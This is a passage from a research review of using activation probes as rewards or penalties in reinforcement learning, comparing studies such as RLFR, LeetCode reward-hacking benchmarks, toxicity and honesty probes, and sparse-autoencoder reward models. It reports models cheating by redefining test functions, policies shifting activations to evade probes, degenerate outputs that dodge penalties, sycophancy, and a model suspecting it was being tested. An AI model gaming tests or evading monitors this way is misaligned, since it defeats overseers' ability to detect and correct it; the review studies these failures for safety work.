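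They also proposed using the probe as the baseline. Each solution's advantage would be the program's score minus the average probe score of the other solutions to the same problem. A baseline b that does not depend on the solution itself cannot change the average update, since

Σ π(y | x) × b × ∇ log π(y | x) = b × ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b × ∇1 = 0

If the probe score were used only as a baseline, the policy would gain nothing by raising it, though a poor baseline could still make the updates noisier. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this method but did not run it, so the case for it is purely mathematical.

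All three designs can make a probe safer, but they need a program that can recognise a correct answer, and feature rewards are most attractive where no such program exists.

### A probe that stopped cheating

In December 2025, Wong, Engels and Nanda published *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark for stopping reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task. It uses the model Qwen3-4B and programming problems from the website LeetCode. Each prompt includes the name of the function that will check the solution, run_tests(). If the model's code defines its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real tests. Passing the tests earns 3 points, and correct formatting earns another 0.5.

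Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. Without any protection, the model found the loophole within about 100 updates in every training run, and the trained models cheated on 79% of test problems.

Wong, Engels and Nanda trained a linear probe to distinguish honest solutions from cheating ones. The probe had an AUC of 0.99, and they subtracted 3 points from the reward whenever it flagged an output. In three runs with this penalty, the trained models cheated 0% of the time. No run produced more than three successful cheats during training.

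The probe was right about only 80% of outputs during these runs, yet it did better than a simulated detector with 90% accuracy, which let one run in three learn to cheat. The post suggests that the probe may have picked up early signs of cheating. A simpler explanation is that the two accuracies measure different things. Each run produced about 51,000 outputs, and almost none of them were cheats, so 80% accuracy mostly means that the probe flagged about one honest output in five. It doesn't measure how many cheats the probe would have missed, whereas the simulated detector missed 10% of cheats by design.

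Using the same probe to drop flagged outputs from training, instead of penalising them, was less reliable. One of three runs learned to cheat. (The post once calls this run a penalty run, but its results and appendix show that it was not.) The probe became less accurate during the run and eventually flagged more than half of all outputs. The few cheats it missed then made up most of what the policy learned from.

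### Ten runs instead of three

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) returned to their benchmark a year later in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, with ten runs per setting and 400 updates instead of 200. They found that a probe penalty now failed in most runs. The main change was the probe's training data, which contained general examples of deception but none of this form of cheating. The probe's AUC on the programming task was 0.84, and it caught only about half of the cheats in a test before RL training.

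A probe trained on cheats from the same task still suppressed cheating, which supports the earlier result. But to collect those examples, the researchers first had to let three models learn to cheat. A developer can do this only for a loophole they already know about.

A detector's accuracy before training predicted success poorly. Simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with random errors, did as well as or better than real detectors of similar or higher accuracy. Random errors gave the policy no pattern to exploit, unlike the systematic errors of real probes.

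The policies first cheated in ways the probe already failed to detect. Later, their activations also shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score, even though the penalty was an ordinary reward with no gradient through the probe. Removing that gradient is therefore not enough to prevent such shifts when the probe reads the policy's own activations. The result does not show that the same would happen if the probe read a frozen copy's activations.

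A heavier penalty prevented more cheating but encouraged more evasion. In the most extreme setting, the penalty grew with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution. With this setting, four runs in ten ended up producing useless answers, such as a program that prints "Hello, world!", because these avoided the penalty.

### The design choices compared

| Choice | RLFR | Countdown, runs A and B | LeetCode, 2025 | LeetCode, 2026 |
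|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the probe | Main reward | Only reward | Penalty | Penalty |
| Activations read | Frozen starting model | Copy reloaded from the policy each round | Not stated | The policy's own |
| Probe | Attention, trained on graded repairs | Linear, at one token | Linear, trained on cheats from the task | Attention, trained on general deception |
| Other reward terms | Text judges for readability and specificity, lower cap for retractions | None | Passing tests, format | Passing tests, working code |
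| KL weight | 0.02 | 0.001 | Not stated | 0.001 |
| Model size | 12 billion | 0.5 billion | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| Success before training | 69% of attempted retractions, 15% of attempted corrections | 55% of problems (A), 29% (B) | About 20% of problems | About 20% of problems |
| Result | More repairs, fewer false claims | Collapse | No cheating in three runs | Cheating in most runs |

Experiments that varied one factor at a time suggest that some of these differences are causes. In Countdown, multiplying the probe's score by the program's prevented the collapse seen in run B. In the 2026 LeetCode experiments, the probe's training data strongly affected whether the penalty worked. Those experiments also varied problem difficulty. With no detector, every run cheated on the hard set, where the model could initially solve 20% of problems. On an easier set, where it could solve 49%, six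 runs in ten cheated, and cheating began about 70 updates later than on the hard set.

The LeetCode rewards show why difficulty matters. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time and its penalty is 3 points. A cheat earns 3.5 if the detector misses it and 0.5 if not, or 0.8 on average. An honest attempt with a chance s of success earns 0.5 for format and 3s for correctness, and loses 0.3 on average to false alarms, which makes

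0.2 + 3s

Honest attempts earn more reward than cheating if the success rate, s, is above 20%, which is exactly the starting rate on the hard set. On the easier set, an honest attempt would earn a reward of about 1.67.

These averages hide differences between problems. Reinforcement learning compares outputs for the same prompt, and on a problem that the policy never solves, cheating scores 0.8 and honesty 0.2. This may also explain why run A collapsed even though its policy could already solve more than half of its problems. When all its attempts at a problem were wrong, the program would have given them nearly equal scores, leaving the policy little to learn from. The probe still ranked them, so training reinforced the wrong answer that looked most convincing.

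This refines the argument that training takes the easiest route to reward. A good route has to exist for each prompt, not just on average. Retraction provides such a route in RLFR, since most of the starting model's retractions succeeded and a good one could earn a reward of up to 0.65.

Goodfire also raised all probe scores below 0.1 to 0.1. If four bad corrections scored 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.09, they would all receive the same score, so their advantages would be zero and training would discard the group. Without this step, the policy would learn to imitate the fourth. Bad corrections that score above 0.1 could still be rewarded.

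### Plausible causes

The frozen copy is a plausible reason for RLFR's success, since it stops a policy from fooling the probe by shifting its own activations, as the 2026 LeetCode policies did. But those policies started cheating through the text they wrote, before their activations shifted, and a frozen copy would not have prevented that. The two studies also differ in task, model and probe, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the frozen copy.

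The KL weight may matter too. In the idealised balance between reward and KL penalty, a bonus of 0.2 multiplies the odds of an output by about 22,000 at RLFR's weight of 0.02. At Countdown's weight of 0.001, a bonus of 0.01 has the same effect. RLFR's penalty was looser than its weight suggests, however, because Goodfire replaced the reference model with the current policy every 192 updates. This happened once during the run, so the policy could drift from the first reference model and then from the second. In the idealised case, that halves the effective weight to 0.01, still ten times Countdown's. Countdown also used a learning rate ten times RLFR's, which may have sped up the collapse.

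There is slightly more evidence about the type of probe. In early experiments for the 2026 study, probes that averaged over tokens or read only the last one were sensitive to answer length, and policies easily evaded them by writing more. Wong and colleagues therefore switched to attention probes, as Goodfire had. But these still failed when trained on data from other tasks, so attention probes are not enough by themselves.

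A larger model may represent truth more clearly and find good behaviour easier, but it may also find subtler exploits. Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated the selection experiment, but not the reward runs, on a model three times as large. The probe's AUC was 0.97 and the gain from selection was 8.6 points.

### When another reward favours false claims

Wong and colleagues ran an experiment related to McGrath's suggestion of adding a competing reward to RLFR. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short biographies and rewarded it for the number of factual claims, the share that were true and the quality of the writing. The number of claims counted double, up to a limit of 15.

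Without a detector, the policy learned to fill each biography with invented dates, names and awards. The number of claims rose from about 4 to 14, and the share a checker could confirm fell from 23% to 11%. When all three parts of the reward counted equally, another policy learned to raise the confirmed share to 49% with only a few more claims. Under the double weighting, its biographies would have earned about 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 for the first policy's.

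The researchers then added a penalty from a hallucination probe trained on labelled data from Obeso and colleagues, but it did not change how often the policy invented facts. A lower threshold, easier subjects and dropping flagged outputs instead of penalising them reduced that rate by only 9 percentage points. A text judge using a stronger model reduced it by 86 points and raised the share of confirmed claims to 32%.

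This experiment is the closest of these to RLFR in subject, but the competing reward is not the only difference. The probe's AUC on the biographies was only 0.68, compared with 0.94 in validation for the RLFR probe that identifies false claims. It detected 68% of inventive biographies in its test data but about 30% of those that appeared during training. It also scored a whole paragraph at once, while RLFR flags a single claim and lets the policy earn reward by withdrawing it. A better test of McGrath's question would keep RLFR's probes and interventions and add only the reward for detail.

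## Does the detector still work after training?

In most experiments that tested probes after training, the probes still worked, although some had to be refitted first. But most of these experiments were small, and few put much optimization pressure on the detectors.

A developer who has used a probe in training needs to know whether that probe still works, whether held-out probes do, and whether a new probe would. If the training probe fails but held-out probes work, the developer still has a monitor. If every existing probe fails but a new one works, the information is still in the activations, but the developer needs the new probe to read it. If new probes fail too, probes of that kind can no longer monitor the behaviour.

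A probe's accuracy can fall because the model writes different text or because it represents the same text differently. Researchers can separate these causes by running the new text through a frozen copy of the model from before training, or by running old text through the trained model.

Training can lower a probe's scores without making it worse at telling false claims from true ones. Suppose a probe scores two false claims at 0.9 and 0.8 and two true ones at 0.5 and 0.3, and a monitor flags everything above 0.7. If training lowers the scores to 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the monitor flags nothing. But the AUC is still 1.0, because both false claims still score higher than both true ones, and a threshold of 0.4 would again flag only the false claims. The experiments in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* tentatively suggest that this kind of shift is more common than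 a real loss of the ability to tell the claims apart.

### RLFR's probes on the trained policy

RLFR used reward probes to score interventions and separate monitoring probes to find the false claims. Training never rewarded the policy for changing the monitoring probes' scores, so those probes can serve as held-out detectors.

To test the reward probes, Prasad and colleagues had the trained policy write 32 interventions for each flagged claim. They used the probes to choose among them twice, once reading the frozen copy's activations and once reading the policy's. The chosen interventions repaired 55.5% of the detected false claims with the frozen copy and 55.3% with the policy. Prasad and colleagues describe this as a test on one seed, but their full results include three, and these figures are averages over all three. They conclude that users can run the system without keeping the frozen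 copy in memory.

This was not a demanding test, because the policy already repaired 52% of these claims in a single attempt without the reward probes. Even a probe that chose at random might have lost only about three points. The test also used the same text for both readings, so it can't show whether the probes had become less accurate on the policy's new style of writing. Measuring their AUC on the trained policy's interventions, with Gemini's grades as the labels, would be more informative.

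The evidence on the monitoring probes is more direct. Prasad and colleagues report the probes' recall (the share of false claims they flag) and precision (the share of flagged claims that are false) for the trained policy. Their full results allow a similar calculation for the untrained model.

| | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, answers left unchanged | 62% | 61% |
| Recall, interventions in the text | 62% | 56% |
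| Precision, answers left unchanged | 90% | 88% |
| Precision, interventions in the text | 87% | 85% |

The probes worked almost as well after training, except that recall fell by six points when the interventions were in the text. In those answers, the false claims that the probes caught fell by a third, from 8.0 to 5.4 per answer, while those they missed fell by only 14%, from 5.0 to 4.3. The policy may have stopped making the errors that were easiest to detect, or its activations may have shifted so that the probes missed more. Running the same answers through the frozen copy would help distinguish these explanations.

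In Goodfire's essay, McGrath calls it surprising that the probe can still detect hallucinations in the trained policy after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The table supports this for the monitoring probes, but those probes did not supply the training reward. Training also changed the policy's ordinary writing very little, so its activations may not have changed much. Prasad and colleagues accept that with further optimisation, evading the probe could become easier than learning the behaviour.

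### Three kinds of probe in one experiment

Wehner and Fritz tested training probes, held-out probes and new probes after making Gemma-3-1B less toxic. The model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and a probe chose the least toxic response as the preferred one and the most toxic as the rejected one. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

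−log σ(β × [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

Here Δ is the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training, and β was 0.1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and no gradient passes through the probe. For comparison, Wehner and Fritz also trained a model on pairs chosen by a text classifier. Before training, 23% of responses were toxic.

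| What chose the pairs | Toxic responses | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes were least accurate after the training that did not use them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training with a probe encourages the model to keep the distinction that the probe detects. This training was also a weaker test of the probe than reinforcement learning would be. The probe only scored responses that the model had written before training, so the model was never rewarded for new outputs that the probe scored incorrectly.

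However, Wehner and Fritz used only one seed and 100 test prompts, and warn that the results are noisy. If the AUCs come from those 100 responses, the classifier's 0.866 is based on only 11 toxic ones. Its standard error would be about 0.07, as large as its gap from the single probe's 0.938. The new probes may have scored only 0.770 because they had few toxic examples to learn from. If Wehner and Fritz again trained each one on 500 responses, only about 55 would have been toxic. The toxicity rates also slightly favour the text classifier, because it both chose the training pairs for its own run and measured the final toxicity.

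In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss as a penalty, so this time the gradient passed through the probe. Fine-tuning raised toxicity from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. With the penalty, the training probe's AUC was 0.942 and new probes reached 0.973. Without it, the AUCs were 0.974 and 0.958. They think the model partly learned to evade the training probe, though the differences are small.

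The penalty was also weak. It could add at most 1 to the loss, while the language-modelling part was about 3.5 per token. In other runs, penalties up to a thousand times as heavy still left 32–42% of responses toxic. The detectors still worked after this training, but the behaviour barely improved.

Research designed to find out whether models can learn to evade such detectors has found that some do under some conditions.

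### New probes for honesty

Earlier experiments on harmful requests did not show whether deception would also remain detectable after training against probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this with the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. The researchers sent gradients through deception probes at 16 layers and updated the probes throughout training. The probes' scores were the only training signal, apart from a KL penalty to preserve the model's other abilities.

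The model became more honest on MASK, a test of whether its answers under pressure contradict the beliefs it otherwise states. A new probe trained on this model then detected dishonesty about as well as a new probe trained on the original. This is stronger evidence than the toxicity study provides, because the training put direct pressure on the activations and also improved the behaviour.

However, the probes were trained on lies that models had been instructed to tell. A model has to understand such an instruction to follow it, which may make the lie easy to detect from its activations. A lie that a model tells without being instructed to might be harder to detect, before and after RL training.

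### Decay without training against the probe

A probe can also stop working when nobody has trained against it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models, froze the probes and tested them after 12 kinds of routine model update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of tests. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of tests and left the AUC below 0.70 in 14%.

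Some probes were much more fragile than others. Across all the updates, probes for private information lost at least 0.05 AUC in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes related to refusals. A small fall in AUC could also accompany a larger practical loss. For probes that detected high-stakes situations, AUC fell by a median of only 0.014. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes prompts, the share of high-stakes prompts they caught fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

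New probes recovered most of the lost accuracy. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones:

a_old ≈ M × a_new + c

The old probe then reads the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, which suggests the information was still present but had moved.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a similar result. Probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a map of this kind restored their accuracy. The paper also describes a failure that a map cannot repair, in which new probes lost accuracy too because the information itself was gone.

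Other kinds of training do less damage. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful prompts carried over from four base models to later models built from them, even though the representations had rotated. The position a probe reads may also matter. In *Represented but misread* (2026), training after pre-training left probes on the text itself almost unaffected, but probes at the position where the model forms its answer carried over only partly. RLFR's reward probes read the whole text of an intervention, which may have helped them keep working. This protection is not reliable, though, because Duan found that probes on responses lost at least as much accuracy as probes on prompts.

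If a held-out probe fails after training with a feature reward, the reward may not be the cause. To find out, developers need a comparison run with the same data and amount of training but no feature reward. Wehner and Fritz's text-classifier run was such a comparison, and probes did worse after it than after the runs that used probes for the reward.

Researchers also need to test the probe before training. In a small 2026 experiment, researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B with DPO. They chose the preference pairs with two probes, one for hallucinations and one for weak reasoning. After training, the hallucination probe had an AUC of about 0.50, while a new probe reached 0.528. The researchers concluded that the model had learned something the original probes could not detect.

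The results do not show whether the hallucination probe still works after training, because its AUC was already about 0.50, or chance, before training. The new probe's AUC of 0.528 was barely better. The test set would need about 850 examples of each kind for that score to be two standard errors above chance, and the behaviour tests had only 25 examples per task. The researchers also found that their first analysis had tested the untrained model by mistake, because the trained weights had silently failed to load. Such an error could make any detector seem to survive training perfectly, so it is worth checking that the trained and untrained models give different outputs.

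### Training with one tool and testing with another

McGrath suggests training with sparse autoencoders and similar tools, which need little enough compute to run on every example. He would keep tools that need more compute, such as activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model's internals, for testing.

Natural language autoencoders are an example of a tool that takes a lot of compute. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found signs that the model suspected it was being tested even when it did not say so in its text.

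Each description takes about 500 tokens. An update in RLFR uses 32,768 interventions of about 180 tokens each, so describing every activation would take nearly three billion tokens per update. Describing one activation per intervention would take only about 16 million. The compute required may discourage developers from training with such a tool, but does not prevent them from doing so.

The descriptions and the probes have different weaknesses, which is useful in a separate test. The descriptions may draw on information that a linear probe can't detect, but they sometimes contain made-up details. They may also miss information that a model can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. But both tools use the same activations, so both would fail if training removed the information from them.

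In one test, AI agents using these descriptions found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model, even without access to its training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The model had learned to hide its motive in its answers, but not from a tool that reads activations, so the test does not show that the method would still work after training against a probe.

### What would show that two tools are independent

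Even if the training probe and the test tool are both accurate, the test tool may fail after training if it misses the same lies as the probe. Suppose each catches 900 of 1,000 known lies. If their mistakes are unrelated, the test tool catches about 90 of the 100 lies that the probe misses. If they miss the same lies, it catches none of them. Training against the probe may leave mostly lies of the kind the probe misses, so the test tool's detection rate after training could be about 90% in the first case and close to zero in the second.

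Developers can measure this overlap before training, but they also need to check that training against the probe does not make the held-out detector worse, as it sometimes did in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*. Those experiments used one model and one coding environment, so the size of the effect may not apply elsewhere. The post recommends that developers have evidence or a theoretical reason to expect a held-out detector to keep working, instead of assuming it will.

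Researchers could get such evidence by training many small models with a known fault, some with the feature reward and some without it, and comparing how often the test tool finds the fault in each group. If the tool found the fault in all of 29 separately trained models with the feature reward, they could be 95% confident that it misses the fault in fewer than 10% of such models, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.05. This result would apply only to the kinds of fault they had planted.

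Checking the tool during training would also help, because the detectors in these experiments tended to lose accuracy gradually. But if developers keep adjusting the training until the tool gives a good result, they are in effect training on it.

RLFR's monitoring and reward probes would be a poor pair for McGrath's proposal because both types read the same one or two layers of the model and were trained on Gemini's judgements. The monitoring probes' good results after training are therefore weak evidence that a more independent tool would also keep working.

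## Does the method carry over to other behaviours?

Feature rewards have had some success beyond RLFR's work on hallucinations, mainly in training models to write useful practice problems. There is less evidence for other behaviours, and much of it comes from experiments that used a probe to detect a behaviour or to choose among outputs. Those experiments don't show how well the probe would work as a reward in reinforcement learning.

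### What a behaviour needs

A feature reward can work for a behaviour if:

- the activations separate good outputs from bad ones, ideally better than a cheap text classifier could
- the probe's training labels match what developers want
- the probe's score stays accurate on the outputs that training produces.

Before training, developers can check the feature by comparing the probe with a text classifier, and check the labels by having careful people regrade a sample. They can only check the score's accuracy on new outputs once training has produced some. The Countdown probe was accurate and had reliable labels, but its scores became useless during training.

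A probe may not need many labels. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, describes a linear probe on Qwen3-1.7B that grades science answers. Its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight, was 0.805 with 100 training questions and 0.834 with 1,000. The probe that supplied the main reward for reinforcement learning was trained on 450 responses, compared with more than 600,000 for RLFR's reward probes.

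### Writing problems of the right difficulty

Reinforcement learning needs problems that a model solves only some of the time, because the model learns nothing when every attempt earns the same reward. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, trained one model, the generator, to write such problems for another, the solver. Running the solver on every new problem would take too long, since a single attempt at a software task can last tens of minutes. Their method, PROPEL, runs the solver on one large batch of problems, trains a probe to predict the results, and uses the probe's score to reward the generator.

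The design follows RLFR, with a probe that reads a frozen copy of the generator. Problems that fail a basic validity check get a fixed penalty, whatever the probe's score. In mathematics and code, a problem counts as useful if the solver gets it right in one to three of eight attempts.

| Problems | Solver | Probe's balanced accuracy | Useful before | Useful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.65 | 10.1% | 20.0% |
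| Code | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 16.6% | 27.9% |
| Software bugs, unseen projects | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.59 | 9.8% | 19.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on useful problems and its accuracy on the rest, so guessing gives 0.5. These probes were weak, partly because the labels were noisy. A problem that the solver has a 25% chance of solving is ideal, but after eight attempts it would be labelled not useful about 21% of the time. A problem with a 50% chance would be labelled useful 36% of the time. Even a perfect estimate of difficulty would therefore often fail to match the labels.

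The gains are still real, because Wolf and colleagues measured them by running the solver on the trained generators' problems instead of relying on the probe. A weak probe can work if its scores are right slightly more often than not and training doesn't exploit its mistakes too much. The KL weights were 0.05 for code and 0.1 for mathematics, compared with 0.001 in Countdown. The mathematics run collapsed when the researchers lowered its weight to 0.02, the value RLFR used.

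The probe did better than the solver it replaced. When the solver's actual results supplied the reward on the code task, the share of useful problems rose only to 14.0%, and training took 53,664 solver attempts, compared with 22,592 with the probe. A likely reason is that the solver's reward was all or nothing, and only one problem in ten earned it. If the generator wrote eight problems at a time, about 43% of these groups would contain no useful problem. Every problem in such a group would get the same reward, even if some came closer to being useful, whereas a probe gives them different scores.

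But the probe's score became less reliable in some ways as training went on. With the smaller solver, the share of code problems about sorting and ordering rose from 32% to 74%. Taking the lower score of two probes only reduced the share to 69%. In a single run, the researchers added a second probe trained on problems that the first had wrongly scored as useful. The share of sorting and ordering problems then stayed at 32%, and 15.3% of problems were useful.

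After training, the software generator often produced bugs that were too hard. On unseen projects, the share of bugs that were too easy fell by 52 percentage points, but the share that were too hard rose by 43. The share of useful bugs appeared to double, from 6 of 61 before training to 29 of 148 after, but these samples are small and the difference is only about two standard errors.

Difficulty may also be the wrong thing to label. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) points out that many software tasks are hard for irrelevant reasons, such as requiring specialist knowledge the solver would never need. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards a problem if training on it would change the solver in a similar direction to training on a set of reference problems. This beat a difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding benchmarks and 2.7 on mathematics. A probe might also be able to predict this similarity, but PROPEL's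 probes predict only difficulty.

Wolf and colleagues also used the same probe and frozen Qwen model to train a different generator, Mistral-7B. The share of its mathematics problems that were useful rose from 7.4% to 26.4%, and the share for code problems rose from 5.2% to 9.6%. A feature reward can therefore grade a policy's text using activations from a model other than the one the policy started from.

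### Answering from retrieved documents

In retrieval-based question answering, a model receives documents and answers from them. A hallucination here is a claim that the documents do not support, even if it is true. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, divided the work among three agents. One rewrites the question, one selects documents and one writes the answer. The agents share a language model with fixed weights, and each has its own small set of trainable weights, called an adapter. All three receive the same reward:

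reward = F1 − 0.08 × H

F1 measures how much the answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, and H is a hallucination risk between 0 and 1. A small network called the critic computes H from the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head produces a vector, and the critic uses only statistics of the vectors' lengths, or norms. Jia and colleagues kept the heads whose norms best separated true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained the critic on the same kind of data and then froze it. Its AUC was 0.76.

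They compared the system with several others, including MMOA-RAG, a similar three-agent system that trains on F1 alone. This table gives the percentage of answers with unsupported claims on the benchmark RAGTruth:

| Model | MMOA-RAG | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 30.3% | 24.7% |
| Llama2-13B | 31.0% | 27.7% |

Average F1 over three benchmarks also rose, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. However, the critic may not be responsible for the whole improvement. When Jia and colleagues trained their system without the critic, average F1 fell by 2.6 points, but they did not report that version's hallucination rate.

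In a second, more troubling control, they shuffled the critic's scores among the answers in each batch, so the penalties no longer matched the answers. On RAGTruth, F1 was 44.4 without a critic, 46.2 with shuffled scores and 47.9 with the real ones. The shuffled scores thus produced about half the gain, although they lowered recall, which the real scores raised. Either some noise in the reward helps, or results vary by a point or two between runs. In both cases, the critic's information probably contributed less to F1 than the first comparison suggests.

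TruthfulQA's labels are a poor match for the task because they mark whether an answer is true in general, not whether a document supports it. In one example, the documents did not give the cause of a woman's death, and the model answered "not mentioned". This was faithful, but the critic rated it high-risk and the reward penalised it. A critic trained on RAGTruth's own labels reached an AUC of 0.74, so the activations contain information about whether a document supports an answer, but Jia and colleagues did not use that critic as the reward.

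It is also unclear whether the same text always gets the same score. The shared model is frozen, but the answer-writing agent's adapter changes the attention layers that the critic reads. If the adapter is active during scoring, training can change the score without changing the text. Because H has a small weight, even a completely wrong critic score can raise the reward by no more than 0.08.

### Sycophancy and verbosity

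Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, penalised it with a probe more than a year before RLFR. Their probe read the activations of a reward model, and they subtracted its score S from the usual reward r:

new reward = r − λS

They set λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the reward did between answers to the same prompt.

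The probe used about 400 labelled examples. On opinion questions, every sycophantic answer agreed with the user, so a probe trained only on those questions would penalise all agreement. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added questions with right answers, and labelled an answer to these sycophantic only if the user and the model were both wrong. The final probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

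To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked models to comment on poems and varied whether the user claimed to like or dislike each one. Starling-LM, one of the models tested, gave more positive feedback than usual 70% of the time when the user said they liked the poem and 7% of the time when they said they disliked it. In the main experiment, another model wrote up to 32 comments per poem and a reward model chose the best. As the number of candidates increased, the gap between the percentages for liked and disliked poems grew with the original reward but shrank with the probe's penalty.

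This shows that the feature is readable and the labels are useful, but it barely tests whether the score stays reliable when a model is optimised against it. Choosing the best of 32 outputs can make any one output at most 32 times as likely, whereas reinforcement learning can raise its probability far more.

Later work suggests that sycophancy is easier to detect from activations in some models than in others. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compares probes with simple text classifiers at finding the steps in a model's reasoning that lead it to agree with the user. The probes were 15.2 points more accurate on a Llama model but 8.7 points less accurate on a Falcon model. For the Falcon model, a developer might do better with the text classifier, which would also avoid using activations in training.

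Prasad and colleagues named sycophancy as a next target for RLFR, along with unnecessary length in code and reasoning. Length is easy to count, so a probe would be useful only for judging which parts are unnecessary. One way to get labels would be to delete a passage of reasoning and test whether the model still reaches the right answer. Because this test takes many runs, a probe could be a useful substitute. But a policy might learn to drop checks that matter only on rare, difficult problems, which the labels would probably cover poorly.

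Prasad and colleagues also suggest calling a more expensive grader whenever the probe's confidence is low. This would help with borderline cases, but not with outputs that the probe gets wrong with high confidence, which training tends to produce.

### Reward models with readable features

Developers usually can't tell why a reward model prefers one answer to another. Two 2026 methods address this with sparse autoencoders.

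Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM. They attached a sparse autoencoder to the middle of a Llama model, removed the later layers and computed the reward as a weighted sum of the features active at the last token:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ

Each zᵢ is the strength of a feature and wᵢ is its weight. The method uses about 65,000 features for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and at most 192 are active at once. Training on 80,000 human preference pairs gave a positive weight to a feature that GPT-4o described as ethical considerations, and a negative weight to a feature for harmful advice. Developers can edit these weights. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety feature, good answers to unsafe requests scored higher and other scores stayed almost the same.

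SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models prefer better answers. GPT-4.1 scored 72.3 and a conventional reward model based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 71.8, so SARM's readability did not reduce its accuracy.

Readable features can also help developers spot possible exploits. One of the texts that activated the "ethical considerations" feature was a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. If that line reliably activates the feature, a policy could earn reward by adding it to every answer. A developer who noticed this could lower the feature's weight before training. However, Zhang and colleagues tested SARM on existing answers and did not train a policy against it to see which exploits the policy would find.

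For SARM, unlike RLFR, Zhang and colleagues retrained the layers below the autoencoder. SARM's features therefore show what a retrained reward model responds to, which may not be what the policy's starting model already represented.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is closer to RLFR because it leaves the language model unchanged. It finds autoencoder features that are active more often on preferred answers than on rejected ones, or the reverse, and keeps the 128 strongest of each kind. It then measures how far the model's activations point along those 256 directions, and a small trained network turns the measurements into a score. Using Gemma-2-9B and about 1,000 training examples, SparseRM chose the preferred answer 90–94% of the time on three datasets.

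Random directions did almost as well, at 88–93%, and a network that read the full activations did as well or slightly better. The readable features therefore added little accuracy on familiar data. Liu and colleagues argue that they help more on new outputs. They used each scorer to filter preference pairs over several rounds of DPO. Accuracy on a safety test was then 79.9% with SparseRM, 78.7% with the full activations and 78.1% without a filter. With 1,000 test examples, these gaps are about the size of the sampling error. Filtering pairs also optimises against a score less strongly than reinforcement learning does.

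A readable label can be misleading. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an autoencoder on reasoning that earned high or low rewards. Its features separated the two groups well, but mostly by whether the solution was complete rather than by the quality of the reasoning. A reward based on these features might only teach a model to finish its answers.

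### Confidence as a reward

Some methods need no labels or trained detector because they reward a model for being confident in its own output. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, explains that this can work if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and is more confident when it is right. But training makes the model more confident whether or not it is right, so the reward gradually stops reflecting correctness. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares five such rewards and concludes that they all eventually collapse, however carefully developers tune them. Rewarding the probability of the whole output favours short answers, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below one. At 0.9 per token, ten tokens have a probability of 0.35 and fifty have 0.005. Rewarding low average uncertainty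 per token favours repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) warns that confidence rewards push models towards formulaic text in creative writing.

### Reward hacking

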